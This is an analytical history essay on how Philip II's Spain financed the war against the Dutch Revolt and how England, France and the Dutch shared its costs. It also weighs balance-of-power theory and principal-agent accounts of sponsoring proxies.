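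By 1646 the Dutch feared France, their ally, more than Spain. They had learned that France was secretly discussing a marriage treaty with Spain that would give France part of the Spanish Netherlands, and the States of Holland declared that an enlarged France would be a dangerous neighbour. Elizabeth had feared the same thing in the 1570s. Zeeland had always opposed a settlement but changed its mind after a revolt of Portuguese settlers in 1645 cost the Dutch most of the territory they had conquered in Brazil since 1630. Portugal was helping the settlers, and peace would leave Spain free to attack Portugal. In return for Zeeland's agreement, Holland offered to pay for a fleet to reconquer the colony. In January 1648 the Dutch made peace with Spain at Münster, leaving France to fight on alone. Spain recognised Dutch independence and gave way on religion, the Scheldt and the eastern trade.

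Relations with England had begun to change much earlier. Edmundson (1911), in *Anglo-Dutch Rivalry During the First Half of the Seventeenth Century*, points to James's proclamation of 1609, the year of the truce, which restricted foreigners' freedom to fish in British seas. It threatened Holland's herring fleet, and the States General promised to protect their fishermen. English and Dutch merchants were soon fighting over spices, and in 1623 Dutch officials on Amboina executed ten Englishmen for an alleged plot. The two countries fought their first full naval war in 1652, four years after Münster. In 1670 Louis XIV promised Charles II of England money to join him in attacking the Dutch, and two years later England and France, their former sponsors, went to war against them.

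## What the war cost, and whether it drained Spain

The Spanish crown suspended payments to its bankers in 1575, 1596 and 1607, between the start of the revolt and the truce. Historians long took these defaults as proof that war had exhausted Spain. Fernand Braudel, the French historian of the Mediterranean under Philip II, thought Castile could run up such debts only because irrational bankers went on lending while its finances got worse. Spain is also a standard example of "imperial overstretch", the idea that a great power declines when its military spending outgrows the economy that pays for it. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) is its best-known statement. I. A. A. Thompson, a historian of Habsburg government, wrote of "an unbridgeable gap between unavoidable expenditure and disposable income".

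Drelichman and Voth summarise these views in order to dispute them. They think the defaults misled historians who had only fragments of Philip's accounts, and that fuller accounts show he could afford his debts.

### Rebuilding the accounts

Philip had only a vague idea of his finances, so Drelichman and Voth combined several kinds of record. They began with the 416 asientos in the royal archive at Simancas. Earlier historians had added up the sums on the front pages of these contracts, which included transfers and currency exchange as well as loans. Some loans also appeared twice, because a commander would sign a contract in the field and Madrid would later reissue it. Drelichman and Voth went through every clause, worked out what each side had to pay each month, and used that to estimate what the king had borrowed and what it cost him each year.

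The records of juros give totals only for scattered years, but here the defaults helped. Each settlement turned the outstanding asientos into juros, so at those moments the stock of juros was the whole of Philip's debt. For the years in between, Drelichman and Voth added each year's deficit to the debt. They took military spending from studies of the separate campaigns. They had no series for the court and the civil administration, so they used whatever sum made the accounts balance, which was 18.7 million ducats over 31 years. Any error elsewhere ends up in that sum, though it is small beside the 144 million they count for war. (They give 146 million in another passage, but the lower total matches their yearly averages.)

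| Yearly average, millions of ducats | 1566–74 | 1575–84 | 1585–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.17 | 7.88 | 9.60 |
| Military spending | 3.40 | 3.04 | 6.95 |
| Other spending | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Debt payments | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.70 |
| Surplus or deficit | −1.89 | +0.78 | −2.71 |
| Total debt | 30.35 | 37.37 | 54.07 |

The Army of Flanders received 77.3 million ducats between 1566 and 1596, about 53 percent of all military spending. Of this, 16.8 million came in 1577–86 and 40.6 million in 1587–96, which leaves 19.9 million for the first eleven years. That was far below the contemporary estimate of the army's cost, which works out at 5.5 to 7.2 million ducats a year for 1572–76. Even if Castile had sent all 19.9 million in those five years, it would have provided only 4 million a year. Taxes and loans in the Low Countries covered part of the gap, and much of the rest was presumably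 the back pay over which the soldiers mutinied.

Philip's debt grew by 78 percent from the first period to the last, but his revenue grew by 86 percent, so he owed slightly less relative to his income at the end of his reign than at the start of the revolt. Rising prices account for part of both increases. Drelichman and Voth put the debt at 5.9 times yearly revenue in the first period, 4.8 times in the second and 5.7 times in the third.

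### How much debt Philip could bear

To decide whether this debt was too large, Drelichman and Voth borrow a formula from the International Monetary Fund. It uses the primary surplus, which is what a government has left after all its spending except payments on debt:

sustainable debt = primary surplus ÷ (interest rate − growth rate of revenue)

Over the whole period Philip paid about 9.4 percent interest, and his revenue grew by about 3.4 percent a year. To keep the debt from outgrowing his revenue, he needed a primary surplus equal to the gap between the two rates, about 6 percent of the debt. His surplus averaged 31.5 percent of revenue, enough to carry a debt of about 5.2 times his revenue indefinitely. He owed about 5.5 times his revenue. Drelichman and Voth regard the difference as minor and conclude that his debts were sustainable throughout his reign.

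Their own figures do not support "throughout." In the first decade Philip owed 5.9 times his revenue but could have sustained only 3.6. In the last he owed 5.7 times his revenue and could have sustained 3.7. The result for the whole reign depends on the middle decade, when the sustainable level rose to 7.5 and he owed only 4.8. That decade was unusual because the Cortes had doubled the sales taxes, the Army of Flanders was costing only about 1.7 million ducats a year, and Philip was in default in 1576 and 1577 and paid nothing on his asientos. In the other two periods his primary surplus covered only about two-fifths of his yearly debt payments, and he had to borrow the rest.

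Drelichman and Voth attribute the debt problems of Philip's last decade to the temporary shock of the Armada and its aftermath. They call the damage mild in the published article, but in the first version they were more cautious, finding the debt sustainable "for most of his reign" and manageable up to the 1580s. The earlier wording fits the evidence better. The formula also assumes that revenue would keep growing, and much of the growth in the 1590s came from record silver shipments and the new *millones* taxes. If revenue had stopped growing, the sustainable debt in the last decade would have been only 2.3 times revenue, less than half of what Philip owed.

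Comparison with later powers supports their argument better. Castile spent an average of 51 percent of its revenue on debt payments. Eighteenth-century Britain, which historians usually praise for its sound finances, spent 43 percent, and the Dutch Republic spent 68 percent between 1601 and 1712. *Debt Sustainability in Historical Perspective* (Drelichman and Voth, 2008) puts Spain's average debt at 42 percent of yearly output, against a sustainable level of 40 percent. With other estimates of output, the figures are 47 and 36 percent. Britain's debt was 85 percent of output, against a sustainable level of 74 percent.

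Britain could sustain twice as much debt as Philip, relative to output, because it paid about 3.5 percent interest while he paid 9. At his rates, it could have sustained a debt of only 22 percent of output. Drelichman and Voth attribute Britain's low rates mainly to laws that capped interest and made it hard for private borrowers to compete with the government. Philip depended on foreign bankers, whom he could not regulate in this way. His most serious financial disadvantage was therefore the high interest he paid, and each default gave lenders another reason to charge more.

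The lenders did well enough to keep lending. Drelichman, describing the book he and Voth wrote on these loans, says that Philip never lost access to credit and could borrow again within a year or two of each default. This understates the delay after the first two defaults, since by their own account serious lending did not resume until 1566. The Genoese lent in groups and could jointly refuse him new loans, and Drelichman and Voth argue that this threat led him to settle with them repeatedly. The weakest part of the older view is Braudel's claim that the bankers were irrational.

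### The limit set by the cities

Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *Debt policy under constraints*, agree that Philip was solvent but explain his defaults differently. They argue that his total revenue, on which Drelichman and Voth rely, is a poor guide to how much he could borrow. His borrowing capacity depended on the "ordinary" revenue that could back juros, and the safest part of that revenue was the fixed sums agreed with the cities in the Cortes. Silver could greatly increase the king's income for a year, but the few juros backed by it sold at a discount.

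*Debt policy under constraints between Philip II, the Cortes and Genoese bankers* (2012), an earlier text of their article, describes how this worked in a kingdom of about five million people. After each settlement Philip had ordinary revenue to spare and could routinely turn asientos into juros. This became harder as the interest on the juros approached the limit, and he had to leave more of his debt in asientos, at about 12 percent instead of the 7 percent he paid on juros. To raise the limit he had to call the Cortes and bargain with eighteen cities, sometimes for years, so it was reasonable for him to let expensive debt build up before he tried.

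The Crown's quarrel with the cities over replacing the *millones* explains the timing of the 1596 default better than the fall in silver shipments with which Drelichman and Voth connect it. Silver was scarce in 1591–94, at about 1.2 million ducats a year, and those lean years may have increased the debt. But the Crown received 6.2 million in 1595 and 3.5 million in 1596, so it defaulted after two very good years. The first term of the *millones* had just ended, the cities would not agree to a replacement, and the interest on the juros had again reached the limit.

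The two pairs of historians also disagree about how much the bankers lost in the settlement of 1577. Drelichman and Voth put the loss at 38 percent, while Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, in their 2012 text, put it at no more than 11 percent. Part of the difference concerns 8 million ducats of juros, on which the settlement cut the interest from 7.14 to 5 percent. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley do not count this cut as a loss, because the king had always had the right to buy back such juros at face value and they find many sales of juros at 5 percent in the archives. They calculate a loss of 1.6 million ducats, all of it on the rest of the debt, for which the bankers had to accept juros paying only 3.3 percent and assets of similar value.

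Yet their text also mentions that 5 percent juros were selling for 85 percent of face value before the default. At that price the bankers lost another 1.2 million, which would bring the total loss to about 18 percent, still less than half of Drelichman and Voth's estimate.

Drelichman and Voth (2015), in *Duplication without constraints*, then complained that their critics had repeated earlier findings without credit and misrepresented other people's work. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2016), in *Respond to "Duplications" by Drelichman and Voth*, replied that this account of their argument was misconceived and inaccurate. On the main point the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Both think Philip used default to get higher taxes out of the cities, and neither thinks his wars had ruined the Crown by 1596. Even Thompson, in the essay that described the unbridgeable gap, called the bankruptcies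 "an integral part of the financial system".

If Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley are right, Philip's enemies could halt his war effort long before they had used up Castile's wealth. They only had to make him spend faster than the Cortes would raise the limit on his long-term debt. His armies could go unpaid even in a year of record silver arrivals.

These calculations leave out the harm to Castile's own economy. The default of 1575 closed the trade fairs at Medina del Campo, the centre of Castilian credit, and they never recovered their former importance. According to the 2012 text, economic growth had stopped by the 1580s, which is why ordinary revenue stopped rising too. It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the war.

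By 1609 the war had repeatedly exhausted the Crown's credit, but it had not drained Spain. Castile could still pay for an army in the Low Countries long after the truce. By Parker's figures, the Army of Flanders received about as much in the late 1630s as in 1587–96, though the money bought less. He attributes the collapse of the 1640s to bad harvests, falling tax receipts and declining silver shipments in the two decades before, and to revolts in Spain, Portugal and southern Italy.

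### If the Armada had succeeded

Drelichman and Voth also estimate what Philip would have owed if the Armada had succeeded and ended the Dutch revolt. They assume that from 1589 the Army of Flanders would have cost as little as in 1577–86, saving 17.6 million ducats by 1596. They also assume he would have collected half the taxes that Holland raised from its own people, or 0.53 million ducats in 1596. He would then have finished with debts of 39 million ducats instead of 66 million, or about three and a half times his revenue instead of nearly six. The saving on the army accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. The rest comes from Dutch taxes and, presumably, from interest he would no longer have owed.

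Drelichman and Voth aim to show that the Armada was a sensible investment when Philip decided on it. Contemporaries did not think it hopeless. Sir Walter Raleigh, who had helped prepare the defence of Devon and Cornwall, wrote in 1614 that England had not been strong enough to face Parma's army had it landed. Drelichman and Voth also include the cost of rebuilding the fleet, which Philip could have avoided if he had won, so in that respect they understate what he would have gained.

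But the calculation depends on the Dutch giving up once England was beaten. Philip's minimum terms for England included its withdrawal from the Low Countries, which would have removed a few thousand soldiers and the garrisons of Flushing and Brill. Parma would still have had to besiege the towns of Holland and Zeeland one by one, and he had needed a year to take Antwerp. Drelichman and Voth describe 1577–86 as a decade without major operations, although Parma reconquered most of Flanders and Brabant in those years. Peace might have cost less than their benchmark, but continued sieges might have cost a good deal more.

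France is a bigger problem for this estimate. The money the Army of Flanders received in 1587–96 paid for troops who waited to invade England in 1588 and then marched to Paris and Rouen. Philip had paid the Catholic League since 1585, and he would have had the same reason to intervene after Henry III's murder whether or not he had beaten Elizabeth. If he had spent only half of the saving in France, he would have owed about 48 million ducats before the extra interest. A victory over the Dutch alone would have helped his finances, but he would also have had to stay out of the next war to reduce his debt to 39 million.

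### What the other side paid

No single set of accounts covers what Philip's enemies spent, but treaties, contemporary estimates and the debt settlement of 1598 give rough figures. The table converts their currencies at four ducats to the pound, three French crowns to the pound and 2 to 2.6 florins to the ducat.

| Payer and purpose | Date | Cost a year | In ducats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castile: Army of Flanders | 1587–96 | 4.06 million ducats | 4.06 million |
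| England: the force promised to the Dutch, at full strength | from autumn 1585 | £110,000 | 440,000 |
| England: the debt agreed in 1598, spread over thirteen years | 1585–98 | £62,000 | 250,000 |
| England: navy | 1588 | £150,000 | 600,000 |
| France: Henry IV's armies, if he had kept them all year | 1596 | 2.4 million crowns | 3.2 million |
| France: subsidy to the Dutch | 1602 | 300,000 crowns | 400,000 |
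| Dutch: war budget promised by four provinces | 1585–86 | 3.24 million florins | 1.2–1.6 million |
| Dutch: taxes | average, 1600–50 | 2.6 million ducats | 2.6 million |

The two English figures for the Low Countries differ because the first is what England promised to spend and the second is what it billed the Dutch. The true cost to Elizabeth probably lay between them, because many companies were under strength and often unpaid, and the Dutch had bargained over the total they owed.

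The Army of Flanders took an average of 4.06 million ducats a year in 1587–96, about 42 percent of Castile's average annual revenue of 9.6 million in 1585–96. Debt payments took another 4.7 million. That left Philip about 840,000 ducats a year for the Atlantic fleet, the galleys, the garrisons of Spain and Italy, his proxies in France and his own household. He spent several times that amount on them and borrowed the difference, which is why he kept reaching the limit on his juros.

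Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley's study of the asientos put Philip's revenue at about seven times Elizabeth's. If that ratio held in these years, her revenue was about £340,000 a year, and her aid to the Dutch took between 18 and 32 percent of it. Philip spent nine to sixteen times as much on the Army of Flanders as she spent on the Dutch, but as a share of revenue, his spending was at most a little over twice hers.

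Elizabeth was also paying for a navy, for troops in France and, from the mid-1590s, for a much larger war in Ireland. In 1588 the navy and aid to the Dutch together would have cost between three-fifths and three-quarters of her revenue, and she had to borrow. At Greenwich, Burghley put her loans to Henry at about £500,000, though he was bargaining and had reason to exaggerate. England eventually recovered about half of the £800,000 that the Dutch had agreed they owed.

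Foreign allies paid for much less of the Dutch war than the attention given to these alliances suggests. On paper, Elizabeth's force accounted for about a quarter of the combined cost in 1585–86, and that share fell as Dutch revenue grew. In 1596 the States' ships for Cádiz and the troops they promised Henry came to about 960,000 florins, nearly as much as Elizabeth's whole force would have cost at full strength. For a time, then, the Dutch were giving their allies almost as much as they received.

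After the debt settlement of 1598, England was due to receive more from the Dutch than it spent on them. Henry's subsidy of 1602 equalled about an eighth of Dutch taxes and subsidy combined, or about a tenth after deducting what the Dutch had agreed to repay England. Both figures use average taxes over a period ending in 1650. Taxes were probably lower in 1602, which would make the French share larger. But the average comes from Fritschy's study of Holland's finances, and if it leaves out the other provinces, the French share was smaller. A tenth to a quarter is a reasonable range for the foreign share in the years when foreign help mattered most.

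The Dutch paid the heaviest taxes per head. Parker puts the population of the seven provinces at a little over a million in the seventeenth century, so 2.6 million ducats in taxes was about two and a half ducats a head. In Castile, revenue of 9.6 million from about five million people was less than two ducats a head, and by the end of Philip's reign about a quarter of that revenue was American silver. Higher wages in Holland reduce the difference. But Holland's taxpayers could see the army that protected them, while Castile's were paying for a war a thousand kilometres away that many of their cities did not consider their own.

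### Why the Dutch survived

In his 1975 lecture, Parker attributes Philip's failure to win quickly to the rebels' determination, the water around their towns, their control of the sea and Philip's other wars. He treats foreign alliances mainly as a way of drawing Philip into more of those other wars.

Water and determination best explain how the revolt survived its first years. They gave the rebels time when Philip's army was expensive and its pay uncertain. Antwerp also had both, but it still fell to an army with the time and money for a long siege.

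According to Parker, Spain concentrated fully on the Low Countries only from 1583 to 1587, and in those years the rebels lost almost everything outside Holland, Zeeland and parts of three other provinces. The next comparable effort, Spinola's offensive of 1605–06, took only a few border towns. Spain had a good general and few distractions both times, but by 1605 the Dutch had twenty more years of rising taxes behind them, a reliably paid army, modern fortifications and a defended river line. Spain's wars with England and France had given them time to build all this. The Dutch needed that diversion to survive the late 1580s and to expand in the 1590s, but by 1605 they could defend themselves without it.

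The new accounts also change the picture of how the diversion worked. Even after allowing for higher prices, the Army of Flanders had about twice as much money in the decade of the Armada and the French war as in the decade before, yet it did far worse. Parker argues that those wars used up most of Philip's resources, but in that case the army should have had less to spend. It did worse because Philip had given it two more enemies to fight. Its best troops were often at Dunkirk or Rouen when Maurice attacked, and the unpaid garrisons they left behind had to face him alone.

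An English or French subsidy of 400,000 ducats could not match an army that cost ten times as much, and Dutch taxes would have had to carry most of the burden in any case. Elizabeth's aid helped the Dutch more by drawing Philip into launching the Armada. If Drelichman and Voth are right, he spent about 20 million ducats on the fleet and its replacement, more than six times the debt that the Dutch later acknowledged to her. Drake's raids had also helped to provoke him, so her treaty with the Dutch was not the only cause. Henry IV probably helped the Dutch most by holding out in his own war, which cost them little and kept Parma away for months at a time.

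Later historians have modified Parker's account without overturning it. Purton agrees that Parma's absence was important, but Purton and Fritschy both give Dutch public finance a larger role than Parker does. Parker mentions it mainly when discussing the end of the war, when Holland was paying almost two-thirds of the republic's budget and wanted to stop. Taxes paid for the garrisons, guns and barges that Maurice used to take advantage of Philip's other wars. Without that revenue, the Dutch would probably have gained little from the 1590s except a pause.

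Parker's lecture covers eighty years of war, and its last part explains why the fighting continued after the truce. By then the Dutch were themselves drawing Spanish resources overseas. They took Bahia, the capital of Portuguese Brazil, in 1624, but lost it the next year. In 1628 they captured a Spanish treasure fleet off Cuba worth 20 million florins, enough to fund the Army of Flanders for about two years at its 1590s level. In 1630 they occupied Pernambuco, the centre of Brazilian sugar production. Olivares was prepared to pay up to 5 million crowns to get Brazil back because he feared that Portugal would leave the monarchy if Spain could not defend its colonies, and in 1640 Portugal left.

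## Whether this was balancing, and what the method required

England and France did Philip the most harm when they fought him themselves, and both put off doing so for as long as they could. Elizabeth waited until thirteen years after the Sea Beggars took Brielle to fight him, and Henry IV left the war once Philip agreed to return Calais. Scholars have attributed this conduct to Protestant solidarity, dynastic interest, fear of Spanish dominance, and the wish to leave the burden to others.

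### Fear, religion, dynasty and cost

Elizabeth's councillors gave fear of Spain as their reason. In 1584 they expected Philip to attack England once he had subdued the provinces, and they wanted to act before he could. Political scientists disagree about what kind of fear makes states balance. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the theory of balancing its modern form, held that states balance against power. Stephen Walt replied that they balance against threats. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, sets out both positions, along with Randall Schweller's view that interests matter more than power or threats.

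Walt's version fits Elizabeth better. Philip was the strongest king in Europe throughout her reign, yet she was content for him to rule the Low Countries so long as he kept no large army there. She feared French rule on that coast nearly as much as a Spanish army. If she had considered only power, she would have welcomed French help against Spain on almost any terms. Instead she spent years trying to control Anjou, and in 1596 she held back the army at Dover while she bargained for Calais. That decision is hard to defend even on Walt's theory, because a Spanish garrison opposite Dover was more dangerous to her than a French one.

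The separate peaces are more consistent with fear as a motive than they look, because a ruler who fights a threat has little reason to continue once it recedes, whatever he has promised his allies. By 1598 Philip no longer threatened Henry's throne, and by 1648 the Dutch feared France more than Spain.

Protestant solidarity explains the volunteers better than it explains the governments. According to Pollmann's *Internationalisering en de Nederlandse Opstand*, a survey of how historians came to see the revolt as a European event, the Low Countries had only a few small underground Calvinist congregations in 1560. Persecution then drove dissenters to Germany, England and Switzerland, where many first became Calvinists, and they came home in 1566, 1572 and 1576, whenever the persecution stopped. These exiles belonged to networks across Europe. Dutch Calvinists worked for fellow believers in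 France and Germany, and Orange borrowed staff from the Huguenots. Pollmann also cites David Trim's research on the English and Welsh soldiers who fought in the revolt, many of whom enlisted out of conviction.

Elizabeth paid the Catholic Anjou, and she kept sending troops to Henry after he had become a Catholic. In her peace talks she was willing to settle for Philip merely overlooking Protestant worship. The Lutheran princes refused to help Calvinists. But religion did affect whom she feared. When Philip and the Catholic League agreed at Joinville to stamp out Protestantism in France and the Netherlands, she had good reason to think they would try to do the same in England.

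Dynastic interest was strongest among the French and the Dutch nobility. Pollmann recounts a 1571 plan to divide the Low Countries among the Nassau family, the English crown and the French princes. Anjou wanted a country of his own. Henry IV declared war in 1595 partly to secure a throne that many of his subjects still disputed. Dynastic interest seems to have mattered less to Elizabeth, who refused the sovereignty of the provinces in 1575 and again in 1585. Calais, which her sister had lost, was the only territory on the continent she seriously tried to get.

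Political scientists use the term *buck-passing* for leaving another state to deal with a common danger, and it closely fits the timing of Elizabeth's decisions. She signed the treaty of Nonsuch only after Henry III, Denmark and the German princes had all declined to act. Later, Henry IV and the Dutch each tried to get the other to draw off the Spanish army.

From 1589 Elizabeth sent several thousand men to Normandy and Brittany, whereas a ruler who cared only about saving money would have done less once France was fighting Spain. Most likely, fear of a Spanish army across the Channel made her unwilling to let the Dutch or the French lose, and her dislike of spending decided when she helped and how little she gave. Both motives appear in the same letters, and often the same councillors held both, so historians will probably never separate them completely.

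### Did Europe combine against the strongest power?

Individual motives do not settle whether the wars against Philip were an example of balancing. Fiammenghi points out that scholars use the word in two senses. Suppose one state resists a rising power and three others do nothing. Many scholars would conclude that balancing has not occurred, because most states chose not to resist. Others would say it has occurred if the one state resisted strongly enough to restore a rough equality of power. Waltz defended both readings without choosing between them.

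In 1585 only England joined the rebels, and in 1596 the league against Spain still had only three members. Someone who counted governments would therefore conclude that balancing had failed, even though Philip did not come to dominate western Europe.

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson examined whether great powers formed alliances against the leading state over five centuries, distinguishing between leaders on land and leaders at sea. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarises their earlier tests, which found that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares the European system with the worldwide system of sea powers. At sea, greater concentrations of power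 led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

They explain the difference by arguing that a land power can take its neighbours' territory, whereas a sea power mostly wants access to markets. Philip was both, especially after he acquired Portugal and its fleet in 1580, and the English reaction to him supports the distinction. Drake and his backers coveted the silver fleets, but England sent an army to the continent because of the Army of Flanders. The Dutch Republic fits the distinction less well, because England and France attacked it together in 1672, when it was among the leading sea powers.

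A count of alliances is also unreliable for a war like this one. It would include the public treaty of 1596 as written, although the secret articles halved the English contribution. It could easily omit Elizabeth's loans of the 1570s and the money Henry sent the Dutch after 1598, when he was formally at peace with Spain. These errors run in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether such tests overstate or understate how much states balanced in this period.

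*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) raises a deeper objection to relying on Europe at all. The editors argue that scholars developed the theory from modern European history, so more European cases can refute it or confirm that it holds in Europe, but cannot show that it holds elsewhere. They take the theory to be the claim that no state comes to dominate a system of many states, because the other leading states react to the threat. Their contributors tested it on eight cases outside modern Europe, including Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and early modern East Asia. The editors asked whether states usually resisted a would-be hegemon, and whether systems with several strong states were more common than systems with one dominant state.

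In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) found no general tendency of international systems towards balance, and concluded that much of the conventional wisdom does not survive this evidence. Rome conquered its rivals, and Qin conquered the other Chinese states. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) commented on the survey in the same journal, in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* The survey's eight cases are too few to establish how often domination is the normal result, but they are enough to refute a law that is supposed to hold everywhere, so Philip's enemies could not count on his failing simply because he had grown too strong.

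Fiammenghi proposes a theory that covers both kinds of outcome. He defines security as a state's chance of survival and traces how it changes as the state's share of power grows. At first, more power makes the state safer because it attracts allies and deters rivals. Beyond a certain point, its allies desert and its opponents mobilise, so each gain makes it less safe. If it still keeps growing, it becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, and the other states give up and side with it. Philip seems to have been at the middle stage in the 1580s. His conquest of Portugal and his subsidies to the Catholic League alarmed England into fighting, but he was never so strong that England and France thought resistance hopeless.

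The political scientist Daniel Nexon doubts that foreign resistance was the main obstacle to the Habsburgs. *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe* (Nexon 2009) argues that the ruler of a composite monarchy, made up of many separate countries, could usually contain a revolt in one of them because the others had different laws, elites and complaints. The Reformation weakened this protection by giving people of different ranks and provinces a common cause, and allies abroad. On this view, Philip's form of government was badly equipped to handle the kind of rebellion he faced, and the revolt's foreign sponsors exploited a weakness they had not created.

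The return of the Calvinist exiles supports Nexon's argument, but the course of the revolt complicates it. The provinces came together in 1576 because of the mutinies, when most of their people were still Catholic, and in 1579 religion helped divide them. Even so, he is right to look inside the monarchy. By the time the other provinces joined them, the rebels had survived four years of war in Holland with very little help from any Christian ruler.

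In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about his review of four books, Nexon concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might survive if it dropped the prediction that systems end up balanced and kept only the idea that states worry about relative power. The Dutch case can support only that weak version. England and France did act against Philip because of his power, but they acted late and separately, and committed as little as they could. The concept of a balance of power took shape largely after their time. In *Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, Andersen traces it from a domestic republican tradition in England to the University of Göttingen, and eventually to American political science.

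### The trouble with paying others to fight

A sponsor's relationship with its proxy is roughly like an employer's with a worker, and it raises what economists call a problem of delegation. The worker has his own aims, the employer cannot easily tell how hard he is trying, and the employer's main remedy is to threaten to stop paying him. Idean Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, applies this reasoning to modern states that support rebels. These states save money and soldiers' lives and can hide their involvement, but they lose control over how the war goes.

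Elizabeth had this trouble with Casimir and Anjou, and then with the Dutch, who cared less than she did about the Flemish ports. She also could not reliably tell whether the States were raising all the taxes they could, and she knew they licensed trade with the enemy.

The treaty of Nonsuch addressed most of these problems. By sending soldiers under her own general, Elizabeth could decide where some of the fighting took place. Her seats on the Council of State gave her information, and the cautionary towns gave her security for her money. But Leicester and the States quarrelled over these arrangements, and England could no longer deny that it was at war. Henry IV took the opposite approach after 1598. He sent money, had almost no say in how the Dutch spent it, and ran little risk of war with Spain.

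Threatening to withdraw aid gives a sponsor limited leverage over rebels. Suppose that their resistance is worth 100 a year to the sponsor and that the aid costs 40. If the rebels would collapse without the aid, they have much to fear from losing it but no reason to believe the threat, since the sponsor would lose 100 to save 40. If they could fight on alone, the threat is believable because the sponsor would save 40 and lose nothing, but the rebels have much less to fear from it.

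The Dutch seem to have understood this. They defied Leicester in 1587, while in serious danger, because they did not believe Elizabeth could risk abandoning them. By 1598 they could defend themselves and France had just made peace with Spain, so her threat to do the same was believable. It got her a settlement of the debt but did not frighten the Dutch into obedience.

A proxy can also threaten its sponsor with a separate peace. In 1585 Davison conceded extra English troops because he feared that some of the Dutch would come to terms with Parma. Henry IV made the same threat to Elizabeth throughout 1596, with less success, because she suspected that he would make peace whatever she sent him. A sponsor therefore has most influence over a proxy that cannot leave the war, but such proxies are often too weak to be much use.

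### Evidence from modern civil wars

Statistical research on outside support for rebels mostly covers the period since 1945. Patrick Regan's *Third-Party Interventions and the Duration of Intrastate Conflicts* (2002) studied 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999 and found that outside intervention tended to make them longer. David Cunningham's *Blocking Resolution* (2010) found that wars lasted especially long when the outside state had goals separate from those of the people fighting. A settlement then also needs that state's consent.

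The kind of support also matters. In *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, Katherine Sawyer, Kathleen Cunningham and William Reed (2017) found that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and weapons. They reason that rebels can use these in many ways, so the government cannot tell how strong its opponents have become or what terms they would accept. The newer External Support Dataset from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research centre, allows finer comparisons because it records which outsiders supported each side in each year from 1975 to 2017, and what they provided.

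Outside support seems to help rebels win as well as survive. Stephen Gent (2008), in *Going in When It Counts*, found that military intervention improved rebels' chances of winning when it was on their side, but did not seem to do the same for governments. He attributes the difference to selection, since governments tend to get help when they are already in trouble against strong rebels. Selection also affects research on how long wars last. If outsiders mostly join wars that would have been long anyway, their help will appear to prolong wars more than it does.

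The Dutch war fits these findings in its length and in the sponsors' influence on how it ended. Henry and James both sent mediators to The Hague in 1608. But the States General was a government with a navy and a tax system, unlike most of the rebel groups in modern data, so the averages are a rough guide at best. They still point to a conflict of interest, because a long war serves a sponsor that wants to exhaust its rival even when the proxy would be better off with an early settlement. Elizabeth, however, wanted an early settlement, and kept pressing the Dutch to accept one after they had stopped wanting it.

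### What the method required

A sponsor can drain a stronger rival only if the war takes a larger share of the rival's revenue than of its own. Philip had about seven times Elizabeth's revenue, so the war strained him more only if it cost him over seven ducats for each ducat of her aid. He spent between nine and sixteen ducats on the Army of Flanders for each ducat she gave, but he would have kept an army there without her. The rise in his spending is a fairer measure. It went from about 1.7 million ducats a year in 1577–86 to 4.1 million in 1587–96, an increase of five to ten ducats for each ducat of English aid, and some of that increase paid for the war in France.

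On this measure, the aid to the Dutch did not clearly strain Philip more than it strained Elizabeth. The Armada added greatly to his costs, but it also forced her to pay for a large navy. The method worked because the Dutch bore most of the cost of their own war and Philip kept paying to fight it for decades. A sponsor could encourage both but could not bring about either on its own.

A proxy has to want to fight for its own reasons and be able to pay for most of the fighting. Holland met both requirements unusually well. After Naarden and Haarlem its towns did not trust a Spanish pardon, and their taxes came to support most of the army. Pollmann credits James Tracy and Marjolein 't Hart with showing how new methods of public finance let the young republic keep going. In the southern towns, by contrast, the Calvinist governments of Flanders and Brabant alienated their Catholic citizens, many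 of whom fled to Cologne, Liège and Douai and became more militant there. When these exiles returned in 1585, Parma chose the new rulers of the reconquered towns from the exiles' religious associations. Philip now had committed supporters in the south, and Elizabeth could find no proxy there.

Philip's own proxies each lacked either a lasting cause or a tax base. The Catholic League lost its cause when Henry IV converted to Catholicism, and Tyrone's Irish rebels had no towns like Holland's to tax.

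The proxy's territory must be hard to conquer, or the war will end before it becomes expensive. Water protected Holland and Zeeland from the start, though the fall of Antwerp shows that water alone was not enough. The eastern provinces depended more on Maurice's frontier towns and the later forts along the IJssel.

Sponsors also need a route to the proxy that the enemy cannot close. Spain could not close the sea route to the Dutch because they controlled their own waters. Overland help, such as the armies of Louis of Nassau and Casimir, was much less successful. The sea also protected Elizabeth when Philip struck back in 1588. A sponsor with a land border would have had to face Parma on its own soil, as Henry IV did.

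It is harder to explain why the target should go on paying for the war. A power with other commitments has good reason to abandon an expensive war, and Philip had many such commitments. Dutch historians long assumed that the revolt obsessed him, until Parker showed how often he put other concerns first. Pollmann considers that work a turning point. If Philip had prioritized the Low Countries, he might well have won in the 1580s.

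Yet Philip would not give up the Netherlands either, because of religion. Pollmann thinks that he and most of the nobles would otherwise have come to terms, as the Habsburgs had long experience of respecting local laws and keeping local elites friendly. The nobles saw rulers in Germany, Switzerland and France making room for two faiths and thought the harsh heresy laws were outdated. Philip refused even to discuss such a change. He therefore kept fighting a war that he was too busy elsewhere to win, and no sponsor could have brought that about. Of the method's requirements, this is the one the Dutch case met most completely and probably the one least likely to recur.

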